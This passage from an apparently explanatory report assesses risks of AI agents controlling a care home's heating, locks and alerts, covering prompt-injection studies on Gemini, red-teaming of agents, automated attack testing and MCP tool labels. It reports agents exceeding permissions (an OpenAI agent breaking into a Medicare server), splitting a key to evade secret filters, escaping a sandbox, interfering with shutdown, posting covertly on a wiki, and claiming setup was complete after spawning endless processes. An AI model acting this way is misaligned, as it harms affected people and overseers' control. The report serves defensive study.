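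Another option is *shadow mode*, in which the agent receives real inputs but software stops its commands from taking effect. The home could run the agent this way for a week and review what it would have done. This would reveal little about combinations that develop over several days, because a route the agent tried to change on Tuesday would be unchanged on Friday.

After scoring the findings, the home repairs the worst ones and the auditors test again. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for prompt injection. Staff reproduce each new attack, generate variants of it, and run the attacks with and without the new defence. They keep some variants out of the defence's training data, so that a good result isn't just memorisation. The care home adds a constraint that a new alert route must not replace the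 old one until someone on shift has answered a test alert on the new handset. The retest should cover a flat battery and a handset out of range as well as one that is switched off, and check that an ordinary handover between shifts still works.

Another team can repeat the audit only if the auditors keep a good record. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* describes VERA, a testing program that saves four files for each run: the attack plan, a log of every tool call, the conversation, and the small program that decides whether the harm occurred. The log includes both the tool's original result and what the agent received, which may differ if the test altered the result. VERA also saves a script that recreates the starting conditions. An audit of a real product should save all of this too, along with the model version, the permissions and every failed attempt. Even then, the agent may act differently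 the second time, so both teams need to run each test several times.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, assessed the risk of prompt injection to people who use Google's Gemini assistants. They tested the web and phone versions and Google Assistant on their own accounts. The attacker needed only the user's email address to plant text in, for example, a calendar invitation. The attack began when the user asked the assistant an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up.

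Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They identified what the user values and who might attack it, then rated the likelihood and impact of each threat. They scored impact on four scales and used the highest score. They then combined likelihood and impact into a level of risk, and repeated the rating with protections in place.

| Impact | Money lost | Daily life | Safety | Privacy |
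|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy to reverse | Slight distress | Loss of non-sensitive data |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Takes some effort to reverse | Serious distress or a negligible physical effect | Loss of approximate location |
| Severe | Under $10,000 | Takes significant effort to reverse | A physical effect that could lead to further harm | Loss of important data, such as calendar events |
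| Critical | Over $10,000 | Loss of a capability, such as an account | Danger to life | Loss of sensitive data, such as emails or live video |

Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. They cover equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do. Most of the attacks needed a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no particular moment (3), the user's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the user (2). The average is

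(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5,

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely".

| Risk without protections | Scenarios | Estimated risk with protections |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing | Medium |
| High | Offensive messages; switching on a boiler; switching lights on or off; locating the user | Low |
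| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Very low |
| Low | Disinformation | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. The table lists ten of the 14 at those levels, or 71%. They may have counted video streaming twice, since they achieved it through both a calendar invitation and an email. That would make 11 of 15, or 73%. They describe all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but for disinformation they relied on another researcher's earlier work, and they present phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had carried out. They did carry out the physical attacks, getting the assistant to open windows, switch on a boiler and turn on lights in an apartment.

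### Scoring a boiler and a window

The open window scored "severe" for safety because a burglar might climb in. Its overall rating of "critical" came from privacy, because someone could photograph the user through it. The boiler scored only "moderate" for safety, because its physical effect was considered negligible, and "minor" for cost, because a user who was away might not notice it for days.

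These ratings are reasonable for the person Nassi and colleagues had in mind, who uses an assistant for email, meetings and household appliances, but they don't suit a care home. If the boiler there feeds the radiators, the attack could kill a frail resident during a heatwave, which makes the impact critical and raises the risk from high to critical.

An open window on a freezing night also endangers life if the resident beside it can't get up to close it. The overall rating wouldn't show this new danger, because it is the highest of four scores and privacy had already made it critical. Someone might then fix only the privacy problem, by hanging a thicker curtain. On a cool night during a heatwave, a care worker might open the same window on purpose. The risk of burglary would remain, but cooling the resident would be welcome.

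The scale for daily life has a similar weakness. Nassi and colleagues rated both the boiler and the window "minor" because they are easy to reverse, but this assumes that someone notices and can act. It would be better to score each finding for the most vulnerable person in the worst plausible weather, and to write those conditions beside the score.

Google seems to have been thinking mainly about intruders too. Its 2024 help text, quoted in Willison (2024), excluded some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras but allowed Gemini to control heating and cooling. The text also told users not to rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop something could cause injury, which would rule out using it for the heating in the care home.

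The likelihood scores have two further problems. First, they measure how easy an attack is, so they don't cover accidents, such as an agent heating a building in July because it misread a schedule. Second, averaging can hide an obstacle that would stop almost everyone. An attack that needs equipment only a government owns scores 0 for equipment, but if it scores 3 on everything else, its average is still 2.5, which counts as very likely.

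The heating system must cap the temperature in each occupied bedroom at a limit the agent cannot change, no matter why the agent switches on the boiler.

### Google's repairs

Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, months before they published. Google responded by asking users to confirm sensitive actions, handling suspicious links more strictly and improving the filters that detect planted instructions. It then reran the original scenarios with many variations and reported that the defences worked. Google's statement calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had opened windows.

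The lower ratings in the table are Nassi and colleagues' estimates for a set of protections they propose, such as isolating the assistant's parts from one another and asking the user before a second tool runs. They are not results from Google's retest. The estimates assume that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. This lowers the average likelihood to 7/6, or about 1.17, which is within the "unlikely" range of 0.6 up to 1.2. One more point on any of the six scores would raise the average to 1.33, which is "moderately likely", and all six medium risks would become high.

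Later attacks suggest that the estimate was optimistic, at least for the defences Google installed. According to ETtoday's *Gemini語音助理爆安全漏洞！智慧家庭設備恐輕易被遠端操控* (2026), SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, told Google about another attack route in August 2025, and Google addressed it that November. In demonstrations of this route, described in Security Affairs' *Fake Context Alignment*, Gemini again controlled windows, boilers and lights.

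In January 2026 another company, Miggo, described a way to get private meeting details through a calendar invitation, and Google had already fixed the flaw by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research said the attack had worked despite Google's changes after the first SafeBreach report.

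Gavish acknowledges that a company cannot "solve" prompt injection and then move on. That is a good reason to put limits on the devices themselves. A temperature limit in the heating controls works even against attacks that nobody has found yet, whereas a filter for planted text has to recognise each new one.

### Twenty people and six agents

Shapira and colleagues gave testers more freedom. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a publicly available program for running a personal assistant, and connected them to email, file storage and Discord, a chat service. The agents ran on isolated servers and used either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

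The testers found at least ten significant security breaches, and the published report describes 11 cases in detail. One agent refused to give a tester the Social Security number contained in an email, but sent the whole email when asked, including the number, bank details and medical information. A rule against revealing particular facts would be equally weak in the care home. The home should instead require that the agent never send any part of a resident's records to anyone the manager hasn't authorised.

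In another case, someone asked the agent to keep checking whether a file had changed. The agent started two programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. Similarly, if a care worker asks an agent in the care home to send room 9's alerts to her handset while she is nearby, the change might stay in place after she goes home. Every temporary alert route therefore needs an end time, after which alerts go back to the handsets on shift.

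These agents had unusually broad permissions, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions, and the testers were AI researchers, so we can infer little about a more restricted product from the number of breaches. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and nobody can calculate a rate from their results because they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. But by testing in an open-ended way, they found problems that a fixed set of tests could easily have missed, such as the agent that wiped its own email software.

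### Automated attacks

Human testers are expensive, and their results go out of date whenever a supplier changes the model. VERA automates much of the work. It used about 800 research papers to build lists of 124 risks, 77 methods of attack and 30 kinds of software environment. Choosing one item from each list gives 286,440 possible combinations. VERA sampled these, removed incompatible and repeated ones, and turned 1,600 of the remaining 39,078 into working tests.

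Each test runs in a fresh sandbox with 72 tools for email, code storage, payments, messaging and web search. A language model plays the attacker for up to ten turns and changes its approach if the agent refuses. VERA then checks whether the harm happened. It looks first at the final state of the sandbox, then at the tool calls, and relies on the agent's words only if they are themselves the harm, such as a password in a reply.

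| What the attacker controls | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | 82.8% | 93.4% | 91.1% | 95.2% | 90.6% |
| The user's messages and some tool results | 89.1% | 97.8% | 95.8% | 93.1% | 93.9% |

The success rates are very high, but in both rows the attacker is the user. The rates therefore show what someone with the manager's login could probably get an agent to do, not what a stranger could do with one email. The four agent programs also ran with various language models, so the differences between the programs may come from the models.

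VERA also ran each test without an attacker. The agents completed the legitimate task 70.5% of the time on average, and some of the failures may be due to faults in the tests. Because these runs checked only whether the task succeeded, they don't show how often an agent causes harm after an ordinary request, which is probably what the care home most needs to know.

VERA may also miss some harm during the attacks. If the attacking model reports that it failed, VERA records that no harm occurred and doesn't check the sandbox. Each test looks for only one kind of harm, so an agent that refused to reveal a password but deleted a rota would pass. None of the tests includes a physical device.

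*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends using automated tests for breadth and people for depth. The care home could rerun all the saved tests whenever the supplier updates the model, and bring in human testers when the home adds a tool or changes what an existing tool can do.

### When the auditors find nothing

One successful attack proves that a path to harm exists in the product as it was that day, but a failed attack proves much less. In Shapira and colleagues' study, several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed, in one case because the agent noticed that the account was different. The same trick worked in a new private conversation, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. The agent deleted its own files and gave the impostor administrative access. If the study had ended a few days earlier, the researchers might have reported that the agent could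 recognise its owner.

Suppose each tester has a one in ten chance of finding a particular path. The chance that every tester misses it is 0.9³, or 73%, with three testers and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, with twenty. These figures assume that the testers work independently. People from the same laboratory often try the same things, so the real chance of missing the path is probably higher.

An audit's results also depend on the testers' access. A tester who can only email the care home's agent will never find a path that starts with an instruction from the manager. An audit team that finds nothing should therefore report how many people took part, how long they spent, what they knew about the system and which accounts they could use.

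A failed attempt to misuse an agent is better evidence of safety when limits on its tools stopped the attempt than when the agent refused, because another team can check those limits directly. When Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez asked their agent for information from restricted parts of Home Assistant, it tried to get the information, but its tools didn't allow it. They don't report how many times they tried, but another team could inspect the tools and try the restricted functions directly with the same login. The care home could test the limit on bedroom temperatures in the same way, by sending the heating system a temperature setting above the limit and checking whether the system rejects it.

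Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also tested how well language models respond to household failures such as power cuts, conflicting sensor readings and threats to life. The models scored between 33% and 49% on a measure that compares their commands with a reference answer. A safe response that differed from the reference could lose marks, and there were only 25 test cases across ten kinds of failure, so the results are too uncertain to rank the models. They are still a good reason for auditors to switch off a sensor or cut the network during a test. An agent that resists every attack may still respond badly when the equipment around it fails.

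## Accidents involving ordinary controls

Accident reports are a useful check on whether the hazards in a worksheet ever occur because, unlike audit findings, they mostly come from people who weren't looking for hazards. Five cases involving heating, door locks, web access and file uploads suggest that these hazards do occur. Three of the cases had physical effects, which were caused by a faulty update or an intruder. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an AI agent hurting someone or damaging a building through a control such as a boiler or a lock.

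### Heating that stopped in winter

In December 2015, the thermostat company Nest sent an automatic software update to its internet-connected devices. A bug in the update drained their batteries, but the problem didn't appear until January, about two weeks later, as one of Nest's founders explained in The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016). A thermostat without power can't turn on the heating, and Nick Bilton, a writer for the *New York Times*, woke up in a cold house after his switched off in the night. Owners had to revive the devices by hand, according to Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016).

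The house had no backup to keep it warm when the thermostat failed. Bilton had a cold night, but Fine Homebuilding's *Nest glitch leaves some cold* (2016) points out that the same fault could be serious for older or ill people, or could burst the pipes in an empty second home. A care home that watched its heating closely for a week after the update would have seen nothing wrong. Radiators in occupied bedrooms therefore need to maintain a minimum temperature even when the agent and the thermostat are both off.

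The second heating failure was deliberate. Late on 22 January 2024, attackers disrupted the company that heats Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people in Lviv, Ukraine. They had entered the company's network nine months earlier through a flaw in a router. Nothing separated that part of the network from the rest, which made other systems easier to reach, according to Security Affairs' *FrostyGoop ICS malware targets Ukraine*.

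The attackers then sent commands to the controllers that regulate the heat supply. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, calls these commands "legitimate" because the controllers normally accept commands of that kind. SecurityWeek's *FrostyGoop ICS Malware Left Ukrainian City's Residents Without Heating* explains that the controllers reported that the water was hot when it wasn't, so the system didn't heat it, and the operators could no longer see what was happening. People were left without heating in sub-zero temperatures.

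This resembles the night in room 9, when the agent relied on an old reading and the alerts went to someone who wasn't there. In both cases the heating stayed off because the information that would have corrected the error was wrong or missing, so the care home's low-temperature alerts must come from sensors that do not depend on the heating controller.

### Locks that received another model's update

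In August 2017, the lock maker LockState sent its older 6000i locks an automatic update meant for the 7000i. The 6000i locks malfunctioned and could no longer receive updates, and the failure affected more than 500 customers, according to CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017). In a letter quoted in Gizmodo's *Smart Locks Used by Airbnb Get Bricked by Software Update*, LockState's chief executive told customers that the locks had failed to reconnect to LockState's service, so the company couldn't repair them remotely.

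IBTimes UK's *Airbnb guests locked out* notes that the locks still worked with a physical key. That helped owners who were nearby, but not hosts who let guests in from another city. No check stopped the locks from installing software meant for another model. In the care home, someone should test each update on the same model of lock before any door installs it, and a care worker with a key should stand by while the first door updates.

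### Agents using routine tools

On 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI had set the question during internal training and evaluation, and the agent was supposed to answer it from published statistics. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agent had difficulty finding the information and took actions nobody had authorised.

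The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, by sending them through a public page. It retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

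Ordinary web access became dangerous in this case because the answer was hard to find and the site had a flaw. The agent also lacked the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised both for the access and for how it handled its response. The agent caused the breach by pursuing its goal badly, with no attacker and no request for anything harmful. In the care home, an agent doing research may therefore contact only approved sites and must report when it can't find an answer there.

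Agents have also caused harm by uploading files. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. The images left the place where their owners expected them to stay. An upload is harmful when the file is private and the destination isn't, so a safeguard has to check both.

Mawson also describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key on GitHub while trying to obtain another team's work. It split the key into pieces to get past security controls, so a filter that looks for secrets in outgoing files may be too weak. It would be safer if the care home's agent could send photographs of residents only to the home's own storage.

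Accidents can happen even during tests. Gemini escaped its sandbox during one test, and Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports another case.

None of these agent cases involved a physical device. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which Mawson cites, includes deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. In late summer 2026, researchers found 18,000 posts that OpenAI agents had apparently left on an obscure German wiki to communicate. At about the same time, people, not agents, carried out two physical attacks on German infrastructure (Machine, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid*, 2026). The Nest and Lviv cases show that bad commands and bad software can turn off heating in winter. An agent with the same controls could probably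 do the same, but this is an inference from how the controls work.

### Could someone have found these hazards first?

A HAZOP of LockState's update system could probably have found the wrong-model update. The intent is that each lock receives software written for its model, and the guide word "other than" gives the deviation that a lock receives software written for another model. To recognize the danger, the team would have needed to know that a lock would install the wrong software and might then be unable to reconnect. The company's engineers could have learned both facts by sending the wrong update to one lock, but a customer would have had little chance of knowing either.

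The Medicare breach would have been harder to anticipate. A permission graph would show that the agent could reach the public site but would have no edge from the public page to the server's internal files, because nobody had meant to allow that access. An analyst using STPA could have identified the more general unsafe control action "the agent sends a request that gives it access the site's owner has not allowed", but would have needed to know that the agent could reach live websites and might keep trying after the published statistics ran out.

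The agent's developers could have learned the first of these facts from its settings. They could have learned the second by giving the agent a question with no published answer and a simulated website with a deliberate weakness. If the agent had sometimes broken in, they would have known to restrict its access without finding the flaw in the Australian site. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, controls to block live internet access, and more monitoring.

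Both explanations benefit from hindsight. Suppose the team examining LockState's updates had considered four properties: the lock model, the software version, the time and the number of locks updated at once. Applying eleven guide words to these properties would give up to 44 deviations, including the one that happened. The team might have spent its time on others, such as updates that arrive during a burglary or drain the battery. Someone who already knows the outcome can easily overestimate how likely the team was to pick the right deviation.

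A fairer test would be to give the original design to analysts who haven't heard of the accident, then check whether they list the hazard and how high they rank it. The care home can do something similar by dating its hazard list and comparing it with accidents that become public later. It should also record the hazards it considered and dismissed, so that if it missed one, it can tell whether it never thought of the hazard or wrongly dismissed it.

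### Why accident reports can't give a rate

Reports rarely include the number of safe uses, which is needed along with the number of accidents to calculate a rate. Even the number of accidents may be missing. Fine Homebuilding reports that the number of failed Nest thermostats is unknown, while Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, describes Bilton as one of "a select few" who had the problem.

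The lack of physical accidents involving agents is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose agents ran the heating in 1,000 care homes for a year, or 365,000 nights, without an accident. If every accident became public, the true rate would be below about 3/365,000, or one in 122,000 nights, at 95% confidence. If only one accident in ten became public, the limit would be ten times higher:

30/365,000 ≈ 1/12,000.

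That would allow about 30 accidents a year across the 1,000 homes. Nobody seems to have published either the number of buildings that agents control or the share of accidents that become public, so the calculation can't be done with real figures.

Counts of agent incidents differ enormously. The Vienna database has 30 since 2022, fewer than the 53 image uploads that OpenAI disclosed. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a count from the news site Axios and notes that most of those incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. These sources probably count different things. A database may record hundreds of similar actions in a company's logs as one event, and the logs also include minor violations that no journalist would report.

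Whether an accident is disclosed depends heavily on who was affected and who chose to look. The Nest fault became widely known after it affected a newspaper writer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed earlier activity after another incident. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, according to Information Age.

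The content of a disclosure can change too. OpenAI first said by email that it had no evidence the agent had accessed credentials. According to Gibson, OpenAI's later statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. An evaluator who read only the email would have underestimated the breach. Nest's public record is vaguer. Google's release notes for three thermostat updates in January and February 2016 mostly list "bug fixes". One mentions devices that "respond slowly or become unresponsive", but none mentions heating.

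Even basic facts can remain unsettled. On the day of the Lviv attack, LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) reported figures from the city and the heating company. Ukraine's security service later gave its own account in The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*. Dragos, the industrial security company that analysed the malware, gave a third account.

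| Account | Extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| City and heating company, in LB.ua | 324 heating points shut down | Repair expected by nine that evening |
| Security service, in The Record | More than 600 households without heat | "Quickly neutralized" |
| Dragos | The company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days to repair |

Six hundred households might be 1,500 people, whereas 600 apartment buildings could hold tens of thousands. Dragos's figure covers all the buildings the heating company supplied, which may be more than the number that lost heating. The city council later announced that heating was back in every Sykhiv building and hot water in 98% of them, according to UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored*.

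The cause is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Dragos discovered the malware three months after the attack, and The Record describes it only as "likely used" there. The router, the undivided network and the controllers' exposure to the internet all contributed, and each would need a different fix. The LockState reports disagree about how the locks failed. CE Pro describes locks that would not lock, while IBTimes UK's headline describes guests being locked out. In a care home, a door that won't lock could let a resident with dementia wander out, and a door that won't open could leave one outside in the cold.

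Accident reports are therefore better for identifying hazards than for estimating how often they occur. To estimate frequency, the care home would have to keep its own records, including every command the agent gives, every command a device rejects, and every cold bedroom, even on a mild night when nobody is harmed.

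## What labels on dangerous tools can and cannot do

Tool labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" take much less work than a HAZOP or an audit, because the developer writes each one once and every application that connects to the tool can read it. Applications can use them to help determine when to prompt a person before running a command. But most of the care home's hazards depend on what else is happening at the time, which a label on one tool can't show.

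### MCP's four hints

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let developers attach up to four labels, called hints, to each tool.

| Hint | Question | Answer if the developer leaves it out | What an application might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No | Skip the confirmation if the answer is yes |
| Destructive | Can the tool destroy something, instead of only adding to it? | Yes | Warn the user first |
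| Idempotent | Can the application safely repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if the answer is yes |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | Treat the results as possibly untrustworthy |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. If a tool has no hints, the application should assume that it can change and destroy things, that repeating a call is unsafe, and that its results may contain text from strangers.

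Hints can expose some design flaws. The HAZOP of the garden door found a lock with a single command that switched it to its opposite state. The command isn't idempotent, because sending it a second time undoes the first, so an accurate label would include a warning to the application not to send it twice.

The heating tool is harder to label usefully. It changes the temperature, so it isn't read-only, but it doesn't count as destructive. Repeating a command has no further effect, and the tool controls only the home's own radiators. An honest developer would therefore give it the mildest label available for a tool that changes anything.

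### What the hints are for

*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on MCP's official blog, explains what hints can and cannot do. The main difficulty is trust. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it couldn't trust. The developers settled on the current rule, which lets an application rely on hints only from servers it trusts.

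Hints are most useful when one organisation runs both the application and the server. For example, a company can let its own read-only tools run without approval and require approval for its destructive ones. It can also combine hints with other information, for instance by blocking open-world tools once the agent has read private data. In practice, most applications trust any server the user has installed.

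Labels on tools are hints and don't enforce anything. A dishonest developer can label a tool as read-only when it deletes files, and the labels don't help a language model resist prompt injection. Hungerford and colleagues recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

A tool's risk also depends on what else is in the session. The danger of a tool that searches emails, for example, comes from combining it with other tools, as in Willison's lethal trifecta.

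### Why one label must be wrong

The same limit applies to the heating. Suppose lowering the heating in room 9 is harmful only when the night is cold and low-temperature alerts go to the contractor's mailbox. If the alerts reached a care worker on a cold night, the worker would find out in time to help.

| Night | Alerts go to | Lowering the heating | If the label is "safe" | If the label is "dangerous" |
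|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Handsets | Harmless | Correct | False alarm |
| Mild | Mailbox | Harmless | Correct | False alarm |
| Cold | Handsets | Harmless | Correct | False alarm |
| Cold | Mailbox | Harmful | Missed | Correct |

Let *h*(*c*) be 1 if the command is harmful in circumstances *c* and 0 if it isn't. The label has the same value, *L*, in all circumstances, so it is always correct only if *L* equals *h*(*c*) in every row. But *h*(*c*) is 0 in three rows and 1 in the last, so the label must either miss the harmful case or flag ordinary use.

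A "medium" label wouldn't help, because all four rows would still have the same label. An application that relies on the label alone will ask for approval in every case or in none.

Labelling the alert tool instead has the same problem, since rerouting alerts is harmless while the bedrooms are warm. It may still be the better tool to label, because alert routes change much less often than temperatures. But to catch the harm, a manager approving a new route on Tuesday would have to foresee the cold bedroom on Friday.

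*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example with no physical danger. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget by €100, and the flight is non-refundable. Each booking would have been fine alone, so no label on either tool could have identified the problem.

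### Twelve hundred prompts a month

A cautious manager might accept the false alarms and require approval for every heating change. If the agent makes 40 changes a day, that means

40 × 30 = 1,200

prompts a month. At 15 seconds each, they would take five hours of the care workers' time.

The larger problem is *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many harmless prompts start to approve prompts without reading them. Suppose that one night a month is cold while the alerts go to the mailbox, and the agent lowers the heating ten times that night. The other 1,190 prompts are false alarms. The ten that matter look the same, because each prompt shows a room and a temperature but not where the alerts go. A tired care worker may also click "always allow", if the application offers it, and then see no more prompts.

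Waiting for approval can be dangerous. The label covers the whole tool, so the agent needs permission to turn the heating up as well as down, and a cold bedroom stays cold if nobody is free to answer the prompt. The agent must therefore always be able to bring an occupied bedroom back towards the temperature in its resident's care plan without waiting for approval.

### What developers declare

Trofimov and Novikov measured how developers use the hints. On 27 July 2026 they copied the official MCP registry, which listed 18,688 different servers. About half had no remote address, so the researchers couldn't query them without installing software. They asked the other 9,234 for their tool lists, without running any tools, and 4,838 servers returned a total of 98,291 tools.

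At least one hint was set on 74.0% of the tools, and 65.8% had the destructive hint. But most of those with the destructive hint were also marked read-only, which makes that hint irrelevant. It was applicable on only 12.9% of all tools, and only 3.1% were labeled as able to destroy something.

One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share of tools with any hint falls from 74.0% to 52.8%. The two figures for the destructive hint hardly change, at 11.7% and 3.2%, so they are probably a better guide to how developers in general use that hint.

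Another 26.0% of the tools had no hints, and the cautious defaults treat them all as destructive. An application that follows the defaults would therefore warn about roughly eight unlabelled tools for each tool that its developer had labelled destructive. Many of the unlabelled tools presumably only read data.

The census leaves out servers that run on the user's own computer, and labels may be rarer there. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. Only 325 of the tools (18%) had any hints, and 7% had a description that mentioned security restrictions or misuse.

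### Whether anything asks a person

A label protects people only if software acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied both the servers that offer tools and the host software that calls them. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

For the servers, the researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 most popular and 800 at random. A program picked out tools that might be destructive, and two language models read the code of 366 of them to see whether anything asked for confirmation. Two people checked 60 of these and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58. The program had missed most destructive tools, so the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to correct their estimates.

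An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, with a 95% range of 82% to 95%. This includes the 20% that have a destructive hint but no confirmation step. Another 9% have a confirmation step that the language model can complete itself, for example by setting an option to "yes".

Yao and colleagues used AI coding agents to trace what 41 hosts (25 open-source applications and 16 software kits for building agents) do by default when a tool is called. A second agent from another company repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result each time.

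| Default behaviour | Hosts |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 |
| Asks before ordinary calls | 7 |
| Uses the hints to decide whether to ask | 1 |
| Uses a language model to decide | 1 |

The destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41. Of those 39, seven asked both with and without the hint on a tool, and 32 didn't ask in either case.

Servers and hosts often leave it to each other to ask the user for confirmation. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation because its developer expects the host to ask. A server can also send the user a question through the host, but many hosts don't pass it on. In the sampled repositories, 168 destructive tools ask for confirmation this way by default, and 130 of them can run without a person's answer if the host can't relay the question.

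Yao and colleagues also tested whether requiring a confirmation offers any protection when the model can supply it itself. They asked five low-cost models to delete one note and planted text telling them to delete another. When the tool required a confirmation option and the planted text didn't mention it, the models tried to delete the second note in 169 of 400 runs. They succeeded in 127 of these by setting the option themselves. One of the five models never tried. In the care home, a person must approve risky commands through a channel that the agent cannot operate.

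These figures describe default settings, which users can change, and the hosts are a selection of popular projects. A broader study reached a similar result. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that only 37.2% had a step that stops a tool from running until someone approves it.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

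An accurate label can become false when a developer changes the tool and forgets to update the label. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to the four hints, but *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for the written descriptions that agents use to choose tools.

Researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. A program gathered each tool's description and the code the tool runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered two opposite questions, whether the description matched the code and whether it didn't. If its answers conflicted, the model compared its reasons for each and made a final decision.

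The descriptions of 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, didn't match their code, and 35% of servers had at least one such tool. In about a third of the mismatches, the description included something the tool couldn't do, which may only waste the user's time. In a quarter, the description left out a side effect. One tool was described as converting a "local" PDF but uploaded it to an outside service. Another was supposed to ask for explicit approval before placing a financial order, but placed it without asking.

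The true share is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that the model had marked as inconsistent and found eight errors. They also checked 200 that it had marked as consistent and found five. The model had marked about 15,100 tools as consistent, so at that error rate it may have missed nearly 400 mismatches. After correcting for both kinds of error, the total number of mismatches is about 2,200, or 13% of the tools that had a description to check.

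A false "safe" label is worse than no label, because a tool without a label keeps the cautious default. Agents can also be too trusting. In SCR-Bench, most agents installed a harmful skill after another skill had endorsed it. When a supplier updates any of the care home's tools, the home should therefore ignore that tool's "safe" labels until someone has checked them against what the new version does.

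### The case for labels

Labels could still prevent many unapproved deletions and payments if hosts used them differently. Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. They then recalculated the results for three possible changes.

| Rule | Destructive pairings that run without approval | Destructive pairings where the server refuses to run the tool |
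|---|---|---|
| Present defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Every application passes on the server's questions | 56.7% | 0% |
| Every application asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Every server refuses if it can't ask the user | 0% | 71.0% |

Asking unless a label marks the tool as safe is the best of these. It works even though few developers mark tools as destructive, because an unlabelled tool also triggers a prompt. In the remaining 5.4% of pairings, the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive, even though Yao and colleagues judged it destructive. Including the destructive tools that their program missed would raise the figure to 10.6% or more across all 41 hosts.

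The drawback is more prompts. Among tools that the program wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairings in which the application asks the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Developers could reduce these prompts by labelling their harmless tools, which takes a few minutes per tool. Yao and colleagues didn't measure whether people read the prompts. They counted pairings, not real calls, so the figures also don't show how many prompts a user would see in a day.

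This rule would help with some of the care home's tools. For example, someone would have to approve deleting a night shift. But it wouldn't prevent the cold bedroom, because turning down a radiator doesn't count as destructive. If the heating tool is accurately labeled "non-destructive", the agent can turn down the heating in room 9 on any night without asking. If the tool has no label, the care workers get the 1,200 approval prompts.

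### Proposals for richer labels

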